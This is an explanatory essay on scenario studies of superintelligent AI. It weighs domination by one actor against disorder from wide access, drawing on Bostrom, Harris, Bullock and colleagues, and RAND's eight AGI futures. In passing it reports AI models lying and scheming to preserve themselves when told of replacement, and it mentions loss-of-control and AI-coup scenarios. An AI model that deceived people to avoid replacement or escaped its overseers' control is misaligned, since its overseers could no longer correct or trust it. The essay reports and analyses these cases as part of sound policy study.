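# Scenarios for superintelligent AI: domination by one actor or disorder caused by many

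## How scenario studies work and what the two outcomes mean

Scenario studies of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe how systems much stronger than today's could change who holds power. Many of these studies include warnings about two opposite disasters. In the concentrated outcome, or hegemony, one state, company or small group uses advanced AI to dominate all others. In the diffuse outcome, or anarchy, advanced AI is so widely available that no authority can contain the harm its users do. Guarding against both is hard because a government that restricts the strongest systems to keep them from terrorists also leaves control of them to a few people.

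Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, while superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans in nearly every field.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast gives an expected future, or a probability for one. A scenario is a consistent account of how events could unfold from stated assumptions, and it is a prediction only if its authors say so. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) illustrates the difference with oil prices. Estimates of 20 and 40 dollars a barrel for 2010 are just forecasts made on different assumptions. Scenarios would also describe the events and decisions that lead to each price.

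Planners use scenarios when they have no sound basis for a probability. An insurer can price fire cover because many houses have burned down, but there is no record of past superintelligences to count. A planner can still ask how a proposed policy would fare in each of several futures. Cornelius and colleagues concede that no single strategy will do best in all of them, so the planner also needs a rule for choosing. One rule is to keep options open. Another is to back the most likely future, though that again requires a judgment about probability.

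Herman Kahn developed the scenario method at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, to get officials to think through how a nuclear war might start, spread and end. He and Anthony Wiener explained it in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, in a passage now online as Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. They wrote that a scenario describes "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged", and that invented crises could serve as artificial case histories where real ones were scarce.

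Businesses adopted the method at the end of the 1960s. According to *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), company planners had come to distrust forecasts that extrapolated recent economic data and ignored the possibility of political or social upheaval. Energy firms had invested heavily in chemicals and nuclear power based on such forecasts, and ended up with too much capacity. In December 1969 the Hudson Institute, the think tank that Kahn directed, began a study of the future of the corporation. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed its own version of the technique, and its history page *Scenario planning* lists Royal Dutch Shell, ARCO and DuPont among the companies that used it.

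Shell's planners wrote six scenarios in 1972 and foresaw a break in oil supply followed by a rise in prices. The Arab oil embargo of October 1973 brought both. Cornelius and colleagues credit the method with later successes, such as anticipating the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s, but admit that it missed other developments, including China's rise and the new scale of global terrorism. Two of the three authors worked for Shell, however, and six scenarios have more chances to match events than one forecast. They reply that accuracy matters less than whether managers come to understand the forces at work. That is reasonable, but it makes the method very hard to test, because scenarios that come true count in its favour, while those that fail can be excused as never having been predictions.

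Kahn and Wiener had already faced the criticism that such scenarios were paranoid, or so far from reality that they could mislead. They answered that planners have a duty to consider how things can go wrong, and that nobody can be certain a scenario is far from a reality that has yet to happen. They also admitted that a scenario dramatises the possibility it describes but may not dramatise the others. In the case of AI, retelling two famous disasters often enough will make other outcomes look less likely than they are.

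### Four ways to build a scenario

Scenario writers have never agreed on a procedure. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) quotes another author's description of the field as "methodological chaos". *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) groups 23 techniques into eight families. Knowing four techniques is enough to follow the AI studies.

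The default method for writing scenarios is a two-factor grid, which Shell's planners devised and a consultancy called the Global Business Network spread. The analyst picks two important factors whose course is unknown, takes the two extremes of each, and writes a story for each of the four combinations. For AI, the factors might be the number of actors who control the strongest systems and the strength of everyone else's defences.

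| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| **Few holders** | A leading holder can overpower its rivals and its critics: the concentrated outcome | The holders are rich and influential, but others can resist them |
| **Many holders** | Any of a vast number of users can do serious damage: the diffuse outcome | Attacks are frequent and mostly fail |

Even this simplified grid is of some use because both disasters are in the left-hand column, so better defences would help whether there are few holders or many. But "defences" covers protection against both a secret police and a home-made virus, and these aims can conflict. Mass surveillance, for example, might catch the person making the virus but also strengthen the secret police. The grid also doesn't show whether the few holders answer to anyone.

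Morphological analysis allows for more factors. The analyst lists the possible values of each factor, forms every combination, and keeps those that are consistent. Five factors with three values each give 243 combinations, which is why Bishop and colleagues describe software that ranks them or removes the impossible ones. Each decision to remove a combination requires a judgement about the world. Suppose the AI example has three values for holders (one, a few, many), two for defences, and two for whether the strongest system is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. That makes twelve combinations. The four that pair an open-weight model with one holder or a few look contradictory, and removing them would leave eight. But a very large model needs hardware that few people own, so its parameters could be public while only a handful of actors can use it at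 full strength.

A grid or a list of combinations gives end states but little detail about how the world reaches them. To show the path, analysts write a branching narrative, which follows events in order and splits wherever a critical choice or accident could change what happens next. If the analyst assigns a probability to each branch, the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities along it. A story that requires ten events, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. Readers easily miss this because each step looks likely when they reach it.

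A forum essay, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, contains a two-level probability tree based on its author's guesses. The author puts the chance that the leading superintelligence project tries for one nation's sole control at two-thirds, and the chance that such an attempt avoids existential catastrophe at one-quarter, so the chance of both is one-sixth. For an arrangement in which no nation dominates, the figures are one-third and three-quarters, so the chance of both is one-quarter. The remaining 58 per cent or so is catastrophe, which makes it more likely than either of the other two outcomes. The author expects it to come mainly from loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people cannot readily stop them.

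In role play, the players decide what happens by acting as officials or company heads would. In a tabletop exercise, they decide how to respond to a written crisis. Bishop and colleagues trace the technique to the war games of the 1950s, in which the US military, and probably the Soviet military, simulated the tensions and negotiations before a nuclear attack. Players can come up with moves that no single author would have thought of. But each game is a single run, and other players might have ended the crisis differently.

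Whatever the technique, the planner needs a way to tell which scenario events are following. A signpost is an observable event or measurement that shows whether an assumption behind a scenario is holding or failing. Bishop and colleagues describe a version from IBM, in which scientists start from several finished scenarios, work backwards to the breakthroughs each would require, and advise the client to watch for those breakthroughs with a plan ready. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) describes a method for finding the assumptions on which a plan depends and monitoring them. A good signpost distinguishes between the scenarios. Progress in the best AI system would be a poor one for the grid above, since both disasters assume it. The delay before an open-weight model matches the best secret one is more useful, because the longer it is, the fewer actors probably have AI that capable.

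### One dominant power or many competing ones

Much of the writing on the concentrated outcome borrows the term "singleton" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

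The other term is "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, quotes Bostrom's definition and tightens it by requiring the holder to have an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. Takahashi doubts that a modest lead in intelligence would be enough, because many problems of prediction grow so fast with their size that extra computing power adds little foresight. If each further step ahead doubles the work, an agent with a thousand times its rival's computing power sees only about ten steps further. He allows one exception, in which an actor gains a temporary edge by luck and makes it permanent before the others catch up. But his argument is about out-thinking an opponent, and a state that could reliably shoot down every nuclear missile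 aimed at it might not need to out-think its opponents.

A decisive strategic advantage is something an actor has, while a singleton is a way the world is organised. An actor could hold the advantage and give it up, as a government does in one story in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*. In Bostrom's account, a singleton could also form without conquest, if support for it grew as more people saw that they needed it to solve shared problems, or if every advanced culture came to accept the same values.

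Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic as well as a world dictatorship. He notes that a singleton could contain many kinds of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does, and he sees advantages in one, including an end to arms races. But a bad singleton would be harder to escape or correct than a bad government is now. When a single country ruins itself today, people can leave, competitors can overtake it, and its citizens can look abroad for a better model. None of this would work under a bad singleton, because there would be nothing outside it, and with good enough surveillance the regime might last indefinitely. The concentrated outcome, in which someone gets to the top by domination, is only one of the orders that Bostrom's term covers.

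Bostrom contrasts the singleton with a multipolar scenario, which *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of his book, describes as one in which no single agent takes over the world. A world with many actors can still be orderly, as in some of the multipolar stories in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, where nuclear powers pool their AI research under inspection, or rivals hold each other in check until they reach a treaty. But an orderly world can also turn out badly. In one multipolar world in Bostrom's book, property rights are strong and machines are cheap substitutes for human workers. Without anyone having to break a law, wages fall to about the price of the machine, perhaps below what a person needs to live, and the owners of capital take all the income.

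The diffuse outcome therefore requires both that many actors have dangerous systems and that defences fail. The typical culprit is a rogue user, a person or small group that uses an AI system to cause serious harm outside the control of any state or developer. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more such a user can do with AI than without it.

Takahashi describes two kinds of world with many powers, which differ in how stable they are. In his multipolar scenario, a singleton is technically possible but treaties or rivalry prevent it, so a shift in power could still produce one. In his ecosystem scenario, AI systems hit a limit before any of them can gain a decisive advantage. They end up depending on one another and on people, much as parts of the internet do, and nobody can switch the whole system off. Such worlds get less attention than they might. According to a forum post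 called *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, most plausible stories in which AGI arrives within a few years lean towards a single centre of power.

### What level of AI the studies have in mind

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and his singleton arises from such a machine. Other authors write about AGI, which might be no more capable than a skilled person, only faster and easier to copy. Takahashi's ecosystem could consist of systems below human level. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future invention might let individuals cause mass destruction, does not depend on AI.

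The risk of domination depends on how far the leader is ahead of everyone who might resist, whereas the risk of disorder hardly depends on that gap and instead depends on how much harm a user can do with the best widely available system, given the defences in place. A model far short of superintelligence could be enough to cause disorder if it gave a user real help with a pathogen. Two studies can therefore disagree about which danger comes first simply because they assume different AI systems.

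## Chaos or dystopia: Tristan Harris's diagram and the narrow corridor

In the spring of 2025, two works presented domination and disorder as dangers that a society has to steer between. In March, Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier published a paper about what these dangers would mean for government. In April, Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk about them at the TED conference in Vancouver. In *The Narrow Path*, a June 2025 podcast episode from the center, fellow co-founder Aza Raskin told Hammond that Harris's talk had borrowed a little from one of Hammond's talks.

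### Harris's two axes

In *The Narrow Path*, the edited text of the talk, Harris (2025) imagines a graph of how society could distribute the power of AI. The horizontal axis, "let it rip", stands for decentralisation, in which developers publish their models openly, governments deregulate, and every business, laboratory and sixteen-year-old can have the latest systems. The vertical axis, "lock it down", stands for centralisation, in which heavy regulation leaves AI to a few trusted players, as it does with defence technology or dangerous biology.

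Harris gives each axis a probable end state. Letting it rip leads to chaos, in which fake content swamps public information, fraud soars, hackers threaten critical infrastructure, and bad actors can do dangerous new things with biology. Locking it down leads to dystopia, in which a few companies or a state hold unprecedented wealth and power, and authoritarian governments use AI to watch everyone. He compares the AI he has in mind to a new country of a million Nobel-level scientists who never sleep, whereas the Manhattan Project had about fifty such scientists.

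Harris says that people who favour open AI avoid talking about chaos, while people who favour regulated AI avoid talking about dystopia. He wants a narrow path on which power comes with matching responsibility at every level.

Harris's graph doesn't make clear what its axes measure. If they measure shares of a fixed amount of power, then whatever individuals gain, states and companies lose, and one axis would be enough. If they measure how much power each side has, both sides can gain power together, and the graph has a corner that Harris doesn't describe, where strong citizens face a strong state.

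Harris also links each disaster to one policy, but the link is weak. In a 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he described how five or six AI companies could come to collect the wages that employers now pay to people. That extreme concentration of wealth could happen under "let it rip", without anyone locking anything down.

Hammond illustrates the trade-off with a thought experiment in which everyone wakes up to find that X-ray glasses exist. People could get used to having no privacy, they could line their walls and underwear with shielding, or the government could confiscate the glasses for its own use. Daniel Barcay, who hosted the episode with Raskin, pointed out that glasses for everyone would bring chaos, since burglars could see which houses were empty, while glasses for the government alone would invite abuse of state power. Shielding would protect people from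 both burglars and the police, but a government could ban it.

All this assumes that people can control the AI, which Harris doubts. He cites models that lied and schemed to preserve themselves when told they would be replaced. Neither axis shows what happens if people lose control of the AI.

### The corridor between a despotic and an absent state

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, take their framework from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty depends on a rough balance between the power of society and the power of the state, which they call Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes. An absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order, provide basic services or protect rights. A despotic Leviathan is strong enough to suppress society. Liberty survives only in the corridor between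 them, where the state is capable and citizens can still restrain it.

Few societies have entered the corridor and stayed there. Officials and citizens' groups both keep trying to extend their power, the right balance differs from country to country, and a new technology can suddenly strengthen one side. Bullock and colleagues therefore think free institutions last only while conditions suit them. They cite an argument that factory employment favoured democracy because it made mass protest more likely and more costly to suppress. By the same reasoning, workers would lose some of that leverage if AI did their jobs.

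Acemoglu and Robinson describe national histories as paths through this space but do not plot them. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four language models score the power of the state and of society in twelve countries from 0 to 10, decade by decade. In the reference model's scores, Britain stays in the corridor throughout, China leaves it for despotism after 1949, and Lebanon ends at 4.8 for society and 1.9 for the state. Most placements agree with the book, but this is weak support because the models may well have learned the book's interpretation in training. Songhori also compared the changes in state power with an expert index and found almost no correlation for most countries. It is therefore hard to tell where a country stands, and harder to tell how far AI has moved it.

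### How AGI could push a government either way

Bullock and colleagues define AGI as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks, which is well short of superintelligence. They examine its effect on decisions by individual officials, the structure of agencies, and how citizens tell a government what to do. Their concerns about officials' decisions are transparency, accountability and responsiveness to changing needs. They suggest that centralised control may matter most for the structure of agencies. On citizens' input, they ask whether the AI would do what people want, represent them accurately and respect their dignity. They discuss the absent state separately, but the danger arises in the same three areas.

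Officials have discretion when the rules leave them room to judge a case. Bullock and colleagues think today's AI should decide only simple, repeatable cases on its own. With AGI, they expect agencies to hand most decisions to AI agents by default, because the agents would be cheaper and better.

In the United States, for example, the Internal Revenue Service uses a program called the Automated Correspondence Exam to audit claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers. The program targets these claims because the returns are simple enough for fixed rules to handle. Claimants therefore face a high audit rate, which falls especially hard on Black single mothers. A more capable system could recognize when a small discrepancy has an innocent explanation and leave it alone. It could also interpret the complicated returns that rich people file.

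If the agency gave that system everyone's bank records and the authority to decide, the system could check every taxpayer for every minor breach at almost no cost. Bullock and colleagues call this "perfect enforcement", and illustrate it with a 2022 recall of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. That is illegal, but police officers can decide when to enforce the rule. A tax system without such discretion would be harsh even if each decision followed the law, and a government could use it against its critics. The claimant would also struggle to hold anyone responsible, since nobody can punish software as they would a person. If several agencies used the same model, they could all make the same mistake.

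But claimants will have AI too, and could use it to set up finances too complex for the agency to follow or to invent false identities. Bullock and colleagues foresee a "legibility arms race" between those trying to make society visible to the state and those trying to stay hidden.

Honest users could also cause trouble. Hammond told the Center for Humane Technology that if everyone had an AI lawyer, people could sue each other constantly and overwhelm the courts. Benefits agencies could be overwhelmed in the same way. An agency that rejects a million claims a year might receive appeals from 2 per cent of those claimants, or 20,000 people. If a free AI assistant could write good appeals, and 40 per cent of rejected claimants used it, the agency would receive 400,000. Many of those appeals may be justified. If the agency relied on human reviewers, it would have to work more slowly or less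 carefully, and it would lose authority either way.

How much the state gains from AI also depends on how well its agencies are organised. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that tested a model for detecting bogus firms. Inspections confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist, but the department had no clear process for acting on the flags, and its follow-up was slow and inconsistent. Even AI that detects every case of fraud doesn't make a state effective, let alone despotic, if the agency cannot act on the results.

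AGI could also change how government agencies are structured. Scholars of public administration distinguish street-level bureaucracies, in which officials deal with the public and use their judgement, from system-level ones, in which software handles routine decisions and few such officials remain. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to make system-level bureaucracies more common. A whole agency might become one system that copies itself as the work requires, or it might keep its existing offices and put an AI agent in each. Either way, the agency would need fewer people's cooperation to carry out an order. Unless someone deliberately builds in wider control, Bullock and colleagues expect a handful of people to end up making the decisions, which they consider incompatible with a free society.

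The opposite danger is that government stays the same while everyone else changes. Bullock and colleagues imagine "AI-native" organisations that coordinate thousands of agents and outcompete traditional hierarchies. Hammond compares the possible result to Uber and Lyft displacing licensed taxis. Private services could settle commercial disputes or approve drugs because the official bodies were too slow. This need not be chaotic, but if a few companies ran these services, people would depend on them for things they now get from a government they can vote out. An absent state can therefore lead to private domination as well as disorder.

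AGI could also change how citizens express their wishes. Researchers have experimented with using language models as "digital twins", which simulate individual voters and could give their views on far more questions than a ballot can. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a twin that represented its owner's interests accurately in 99 per cent of cases would be a reasonable proxy when the owner lacked time or knowledge. AGI could also draft and rank the proposals, leaving elected representatives with little to do except oversee it. If the twins were wrong in 1 per cent of cases and every error favoured the same side, the margin in a two-sided vote could move by two percentage points, enough to decide a close election. Whoever trained the twins could cause this deliberately, allowing a government to claim consent that its citizens had not given.

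Outsiders could exploit the same channel. Bullock and colleagues warn that malicious actors might use widely available AGI to undermine elections, manipulate public opinion or coordinate insurgencies. If citizens no longer believe the result of a vote, their government may be unable to act even when its agencies work well.

### Whether the corridor is getting narrower

Bullock and colleagues establish that the corridor has two edges and that AGI could push a society hard towards either. This doesn't show that the safe region is shrinking. As Songhori draws it from the book, the corridor widens as state and society grow strong together, because liberty becomes easier to sustain. Hammond says AI strengthens state and society at once. If both claims are right, AI could move a society to a safer position than it is in now.

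The corridor widens as state and society both gain power, but a country can leave it if one side gains power first. Suppose, for illustration, that liberty survives as long as neither side has more than one and a half times the power of the other. If society's power is 4, the state's can be anywhere from about 2.7 to 6. If society's power doubles to 8, the safe range for the state doubles in width and runs from about 5.3 to 12. But if the state gets AI first and goes from 4 to 8 while society is still at 4, the country has left the corridor. The state can then use its lead to stop citizens from catching up, and the country may never reach the wider part of the corridor.

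Two years earlier, in *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar made the stronger claim that the chance of avoiding both "techno-authoritarian dystopia" and "openness-induced catastrophe" shrinks as technology becomes cheaper, more powerful and more widespread and the risks accumulate. Accumulating risk doesn't by itself mean that the path is narrowing. A society with a constant 2 per cent chance each year of falling into one or the other has only a 36 per cent chance of avoiding both for fifty years. Falling technology costs are a better argument for a narrowing path, but they can also make protection cheaper. A review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* finds that the book overstates the threat from AI and synthetic biology.

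Showing that the corridor is closing would require comparing the least surveillance and control that could prevent a catastrophe with the most that a free society can survive. Once the minimum exceeds the maximum, no safe region is left. Bostrom's remedy for his vulnerable world is very intrusive surveillance, which implies that the minimum could rise a long way. Perfect enforcement is a reason to think that the maximum is falling, because AI lets a government do much more with the records it already holds. Bullock and colleagues give reasons to worry about both trends but don't estimate either limit, and some of the tools they recommend would raise the maximum by letting a free society tolerate more oversight than it can now.

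### Whether fear of chaos leads to dystopia

Even a wide corridor would be dangerous if a society that touched one edge tended to overcorrect towards the other. Harris only hints at this when he imagines a listener who, "in response to chaos", proposes to lock AI down. Raskin goes further and says that growing chaos will make a move to dystopia more likely. In the talk as delivered, transcribed as *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*, Harris called chaos an "endgame attractor", which suggests a state that a system tends towards on its own. The edited text uses the milder phrase "probable outcome".

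Some historical evidence supports the idea. Hammond points to the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in 2010, when people used Facebook to organise against weak governments. He says that China and other countries saw this and decided they had to control information. Songhori finds a similar pattern in the scores for China after 1949 and Iran after 1979, where revolution briefly increased society's power before the new state demobilised the people who had carried it out. But China was already censoring the internet before the Arab Spring, so the uprisings can only explain why it tightened control. The scores also come from language models, which may be repeating a familiar account of these revolutions.

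Governments have also met unrest with concessions. Bullock and colleagues note that in the early twentieth century, democratic states responded to mass movements with social security and collective bargaining, which helped offset the rise of populist socialism. This worked because the workers wanted things a government could give them. Someone who plans to release a home-made virus may have no demands that anyone could meet, so governments are more likely to use control against rogue users than they were against strikers.

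Harris gives no example of the opposite swing, in which fear of domination leads people to spread AI until order breaks down. For instance, a developer who distrusts both governments and large companies has a reason to publish a powerful model's weights before either can prevent it. Nobody can recall the model once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas a legislature can repeal a mistaken restriction as long as it is still free to do so.

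### What citizens and defenders gain from wide access

Harris argues that decentralisation leads to chaos without considering what defenders would do with the same systems. Bullock and colleagues mention an AI agent that found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software. A developer who finds such a flaw first can repair it. Bullock and colleagues also expect personal agents to help people negotiate with one another, protect their data, and take part in public consultations with millions of others.

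Community Notes, on the social network X, is their working example of a system that relies on ordinary users. Users write corrections to posts, and the published algorithm favours notes supported by people on different ends of the political spectrum. Hammond contrasts this with the network's earlier approach, in which a central team decided which posts broke the rules.

If wide access strengthens citizens in this way, it also helps them restrain a stronger state, as the corridor requires. Supporters of decentralised defensive development base their strategy on this idea. They want to speed up protective technologies while keeping control of them dispersed.

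The argument works best where attackers and defenders need the same information, as with software flaws, and defenders can act on it quickly. It is weaker where nobody has a commercial reason to pay for protection. Raskin told the Center for Humane Technology's listeners that venture capitalists generally won't fund society's defences. He cited cybersecurity, where companies had no strong incentive to protect infrastructure as it went digital, and called for public investment on the scale of the Apollo programme.

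Some protections also shield the wrong people. Encryption that hides a dissident from the secret police will also hide a terrorist. Bullock and colleagues accept this and suggest that the law might allow "authorized privacy piercing" in narrowly defined circumstances, which would require citizens to trust whoever authorises it.

### The proposed remedies

Bullock and colleagues want governments to use AGI under human oversight, with elected officials still able to hold the system to account. They recommend research into why AI systems decide as they do, and privacy tools that let an agency learn one fact without seeing the rest of a file. In the tax credit case, the agency could confirm that a claimant's income was below the limit without reading her bank statements. They also propose rules for the use of AGI outside government and updated competition law to counter the absent state. They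 would test new arrangements locally before applying them widely.

Hammond's priority is for the public sector to adopt AI faster, so that private users do not overwhelm it. He would also oversee the leading AI developers more strictly while removing many older regulations in other sectors. He thinks some kind of surveillance state is probably inevitable and that the open question is what limits it will have. But an agency can buy an AI system in months, whereas a legislature may take years to write those limits. Until they exist, faster adoption makes a despotic state more likely, even though it protects against an absent one.

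Harris's proposals are modest compared with the disasters he describes. To prevent chaos, he would restrict manipulative AI companions for children and make developers liable for harm their products cause. Liability may make developers more careful, but none could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic. To prevent dystopia, he proposes campaigns against pervasive surveillance and better protection for whistleblowers. Harris is encouraged by the nuclear test ban and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, but admits that AI is a much harder problem.

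In his 2026 interview on The Great Simplification, Harris jokingly described a world that had already solved the problem. People there had seen that they were spreading power faster than wisdom and had put limits on decentralising AI.

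## RAND's eight futures for artificial general intelligence

The narrow corridor is about the balance between a state and its citizens. Governments also worry about the balance between states, and in July 2025 RAND published eight scenarios of how AGI might upset it. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) wrote *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* for American policymakers. They assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. Their scenarios include versions of both the concentrated and the diffuse outcome, and the paper explains what would have to be true for each scenario to happen.

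### How the researchers arrived at eight scenarios

Much of the team had published a simpler set of scenarios two years earlier. In *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) sorted four scenarios by who controlled AI: American companies, the US government, Chinese organisations that surprised the world with a breakthrough, or an international consortium of governments and companies. All four assumed that someone was in control, even though the researchers expected powerful AI to spread widely and doubted that regulation could contain it.

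For the 2025 study, the team first reviewed the academic literature, but it was thin, so they also read what companies, journalists and technologists had said about the subject. They then drafted five scenarios and discussed them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and writers on geopolitics, some of them former policymakers. Governance succeeded in two drafts, either by keeping AGI under control while it sped up scientific discovery or by halting its development. It failed in the other three. AGI itself prevailed in one, a single country or alliance dominated in "The SuperAGIPower", and nonstate actors used AGI to weaken states in "Anarchy".

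The interviewers asked which outcome was most likely, which was best, and what would happen if the US government nationalised the computing power needed to train models. The study summarises the main themes of the answers but doesn't include how many people raised each theme. Most interviewees disliked the idea of scoring the future as a win or a loss for the United States. They kept returning to how many actors would develop AGI, which the team made one of the two axes of the final version.

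In the drafts, "The SuperAGIPower" was a failure of governance whichever country dominated. The final version has separate scenarios for domination by China and by the United States, and it counts the American one as a good result.

### Assumption-based planning

Pavel and colleagues drew on assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army around 1990. The Army had been trying to plan thirty years ahead by extrapolating from trends, but this was little help once the Soviet bloc collapsed. The new method starts from an existing plan instead.

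RAND's 1993 manual divides the method into five steps. Planners first list the important assumptions, those whose failure would force a significant change to the plan. They then identify the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could overturn within the period of the plan. For each vulnerable assumption, they choose a signpost to watch. They also look for shaping actions, which influence whether the assumption holds, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

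Suppose a government plans to stay ahead in AI by denying its rival advanced chips. The plan assumes the rival can't make its own, so one signpost would be the number of advanced chips the rival's factories produce each month. Persuading allies not to sell the rival chip-making machines would be a shaping action, and strengthening the government's own networks against AI-assisted attacks would be a hedging action. The signpost has to be hard to fake, because the rival has reasons to hide a factory or exaggerate its output.

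Businesses have used the method too. In late 2000, the method's developers told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. According to RAND's 2002 book, the head of planning was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished.

Pavel and colleagues have no plan to examine, so they use the method unusually, starting from imagined end states and discussing what each one assumes. They say the method helped them find signposts, but they don't list any signs that an assumption is failing, so readers have to work out what would invalidate each scenario.

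The first scenario, in which a coalition of democracies leads, is the closest to a plan. Pavel and colleagues say it reflects what many policymakers and technologists hope for. Several of the darker scenarios describe what could happen if one of the first scenario's assumptions failed.

### The grid

The rows of the grid show how many actors develop AGI, and the columns show who gains power from it.

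| | Empowers the United States | Empowers US adversaries | Disempowers both | Development is halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decentralised: several actors race closely** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **Centralised: one actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Some of the scenarios fit their columns badly. Cold War 2 ends with the United States and China roughly equal in economic and military power. It counts as a gain for America's adversaries only because the United States has lost its lead. In The Corked Bottle, an AI accident leads to a treaty that limits AGI and lets inspectors monitor data centres, but both powers secretly continue developing it at a slower pace. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears that it will fall behind permanently and considers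 seizing what it needs, perhaps by threatening Taiwan. The scenario ends without showing how AGI development stops.

Pavel and colleagues also considered adding a fifth column for futures in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power over the rest of the world. They merged these futures into the first two columns because one side usually gains more. But for a country in neither camp, domination by two superpowers might be little better than domination by one.

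The rows are a bigger problem because "decentralised" covers both Cold War 2, which has two main developers, and The Wild Frontier, which has states, companies and possibly individuals. Two governments can negotiate, watch each other and threaten to retaliate. None of that works with a million anonymous users, so going from two holders to a million affects the risk of disorder much more than going from one to two. The AGI Coup is in the centralised row even though several companies are racing in that scenario.

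### What makes development centralised or decentralised

Cost is the most obvious factor in how many actors can develop AGI. If AGI requires enormous computing power, only rich companies and states can build it, but a technical breakthrough could suddenly make it affordable to many others. Governments can also influence this number through export controls on chips, rules about who may do AI research, and decisions to fund a few laboratories or many.

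Sharing research can centralise development, as when countries pool their work in a formal coalition, or spread it, as when researchers publish openly. Once a model exists, its owner can easily distribute it because it is mainly software. Pavel and colleagues therefore think that developers' motives matter as well as their number. A single idealistic laboratory could spread the technology more widely than ten cautious ones that keep their models to themselves.

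This last case shows a weakness in the axis, which measures who develops AGI rather than who can use it. A world with one developer would be in the centralised row even if that developer published its model and rogue users everywhere downloaded it. Conversely, several companies could each build AGI but let customers use it only through the companies' servers.

The two RAND studies also disagree about how much choice governments have. The 2023 paper argues that AI has no obvious inputs to control, since data and computing power are widely available, and that governments should concentrate on limiting the damage. The 2025 study treats chips as an input that governments can restrict, at least with their allies' help. If the earlier view is right, a government may not be able to choose its row.

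### How decentralised development could end well

In the scenario "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. Defensive uses keep pace with offensive ones, so nobody gains a sudden military advantage. Wide use makes society more resilient by giving people cheap and effective tools against cyberattacks and other abuses. The United States and its allies restrict access to chips and data, so China and Russia struggle to make full use of their own breakthroughs. The democracies adopt AGI faster, and their lead grows.

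The scenario depends on the United States staying ahead in research and continuing to attract talent. AGI also has to be profitable, because private firms would otherwise stop funding it. Allies have to enforce export controls together, and developers have to make AGI reliable. Pavel and colleagues say they don't know whether technical leadership brings a lasting geopolitical advantage, since a country that copies quickly might get most of the benefit.

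The Wild Frontier is in the same row but has a bad outcome. States fail to control the spread of chips, and powerful models spread because their developers publish them, thieves steal them, or AGI is cheap to build. Companies automate work as fast as they can, criminals launch sophisticated cyberattacks, and political radicals gain abilities that only states used to have. Less careful developers train superintelligent systems, some of which malfunction and damage critical infrastructure. People also give AI systems tasks too complicated for anyone to check. Governments have to deal with all this at once, and they lose power as they run short of resources.

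| | Coalition of Democracies | The Wild Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of AGI** | High enough for a shortage of chips to hold rivals back | Low |
| **Export controls** | Allies enforce them together | They fail |
| **Attack and defence** | Defence keeps pace | Unstated |
| **Safety** | Developers make AGI reliable | Some developers ignore safety standards |

Pavel and colleagues discuss the offence-defence balance, or whether a technology makes attack or defence cheaper and more effective, in other scenarios but not in this one. This gap in the table matters because defenders would have cheap AGI too, and a state could afford to run many more copies of it than a criminal gang. States would lose power to such groups only if attackers had some advantage that this extra computing power couldn't overcome. Otherwise, the world might be expensive and unpleasant to protect without falling into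 anarchy.

If the allies' export controls failed but the rest of the coalition scenario stayed the same, China would catch up, and the likely result would be something like Cold War 2. If the controls held but defence fell behind, the public in the democracies would already have systems that can do serious harm. Their governments would then have a strong reason to take those systems away, which would lead towards the concentrated outcome. The Wild Frontier seems to require both that the export controls fail and that defence falls behind.

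Pavel and colleagues compare the possible spread of AI with the 1960s, when China's first nuclear test made it seem possible that many more states would build the bomb. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. That is encouraging, but enriched uranium is hard to make and, unlike software, can't be sent over the internet. The comparison is therefore better evidence that such fears can turn out wrong than that AI won't spread.

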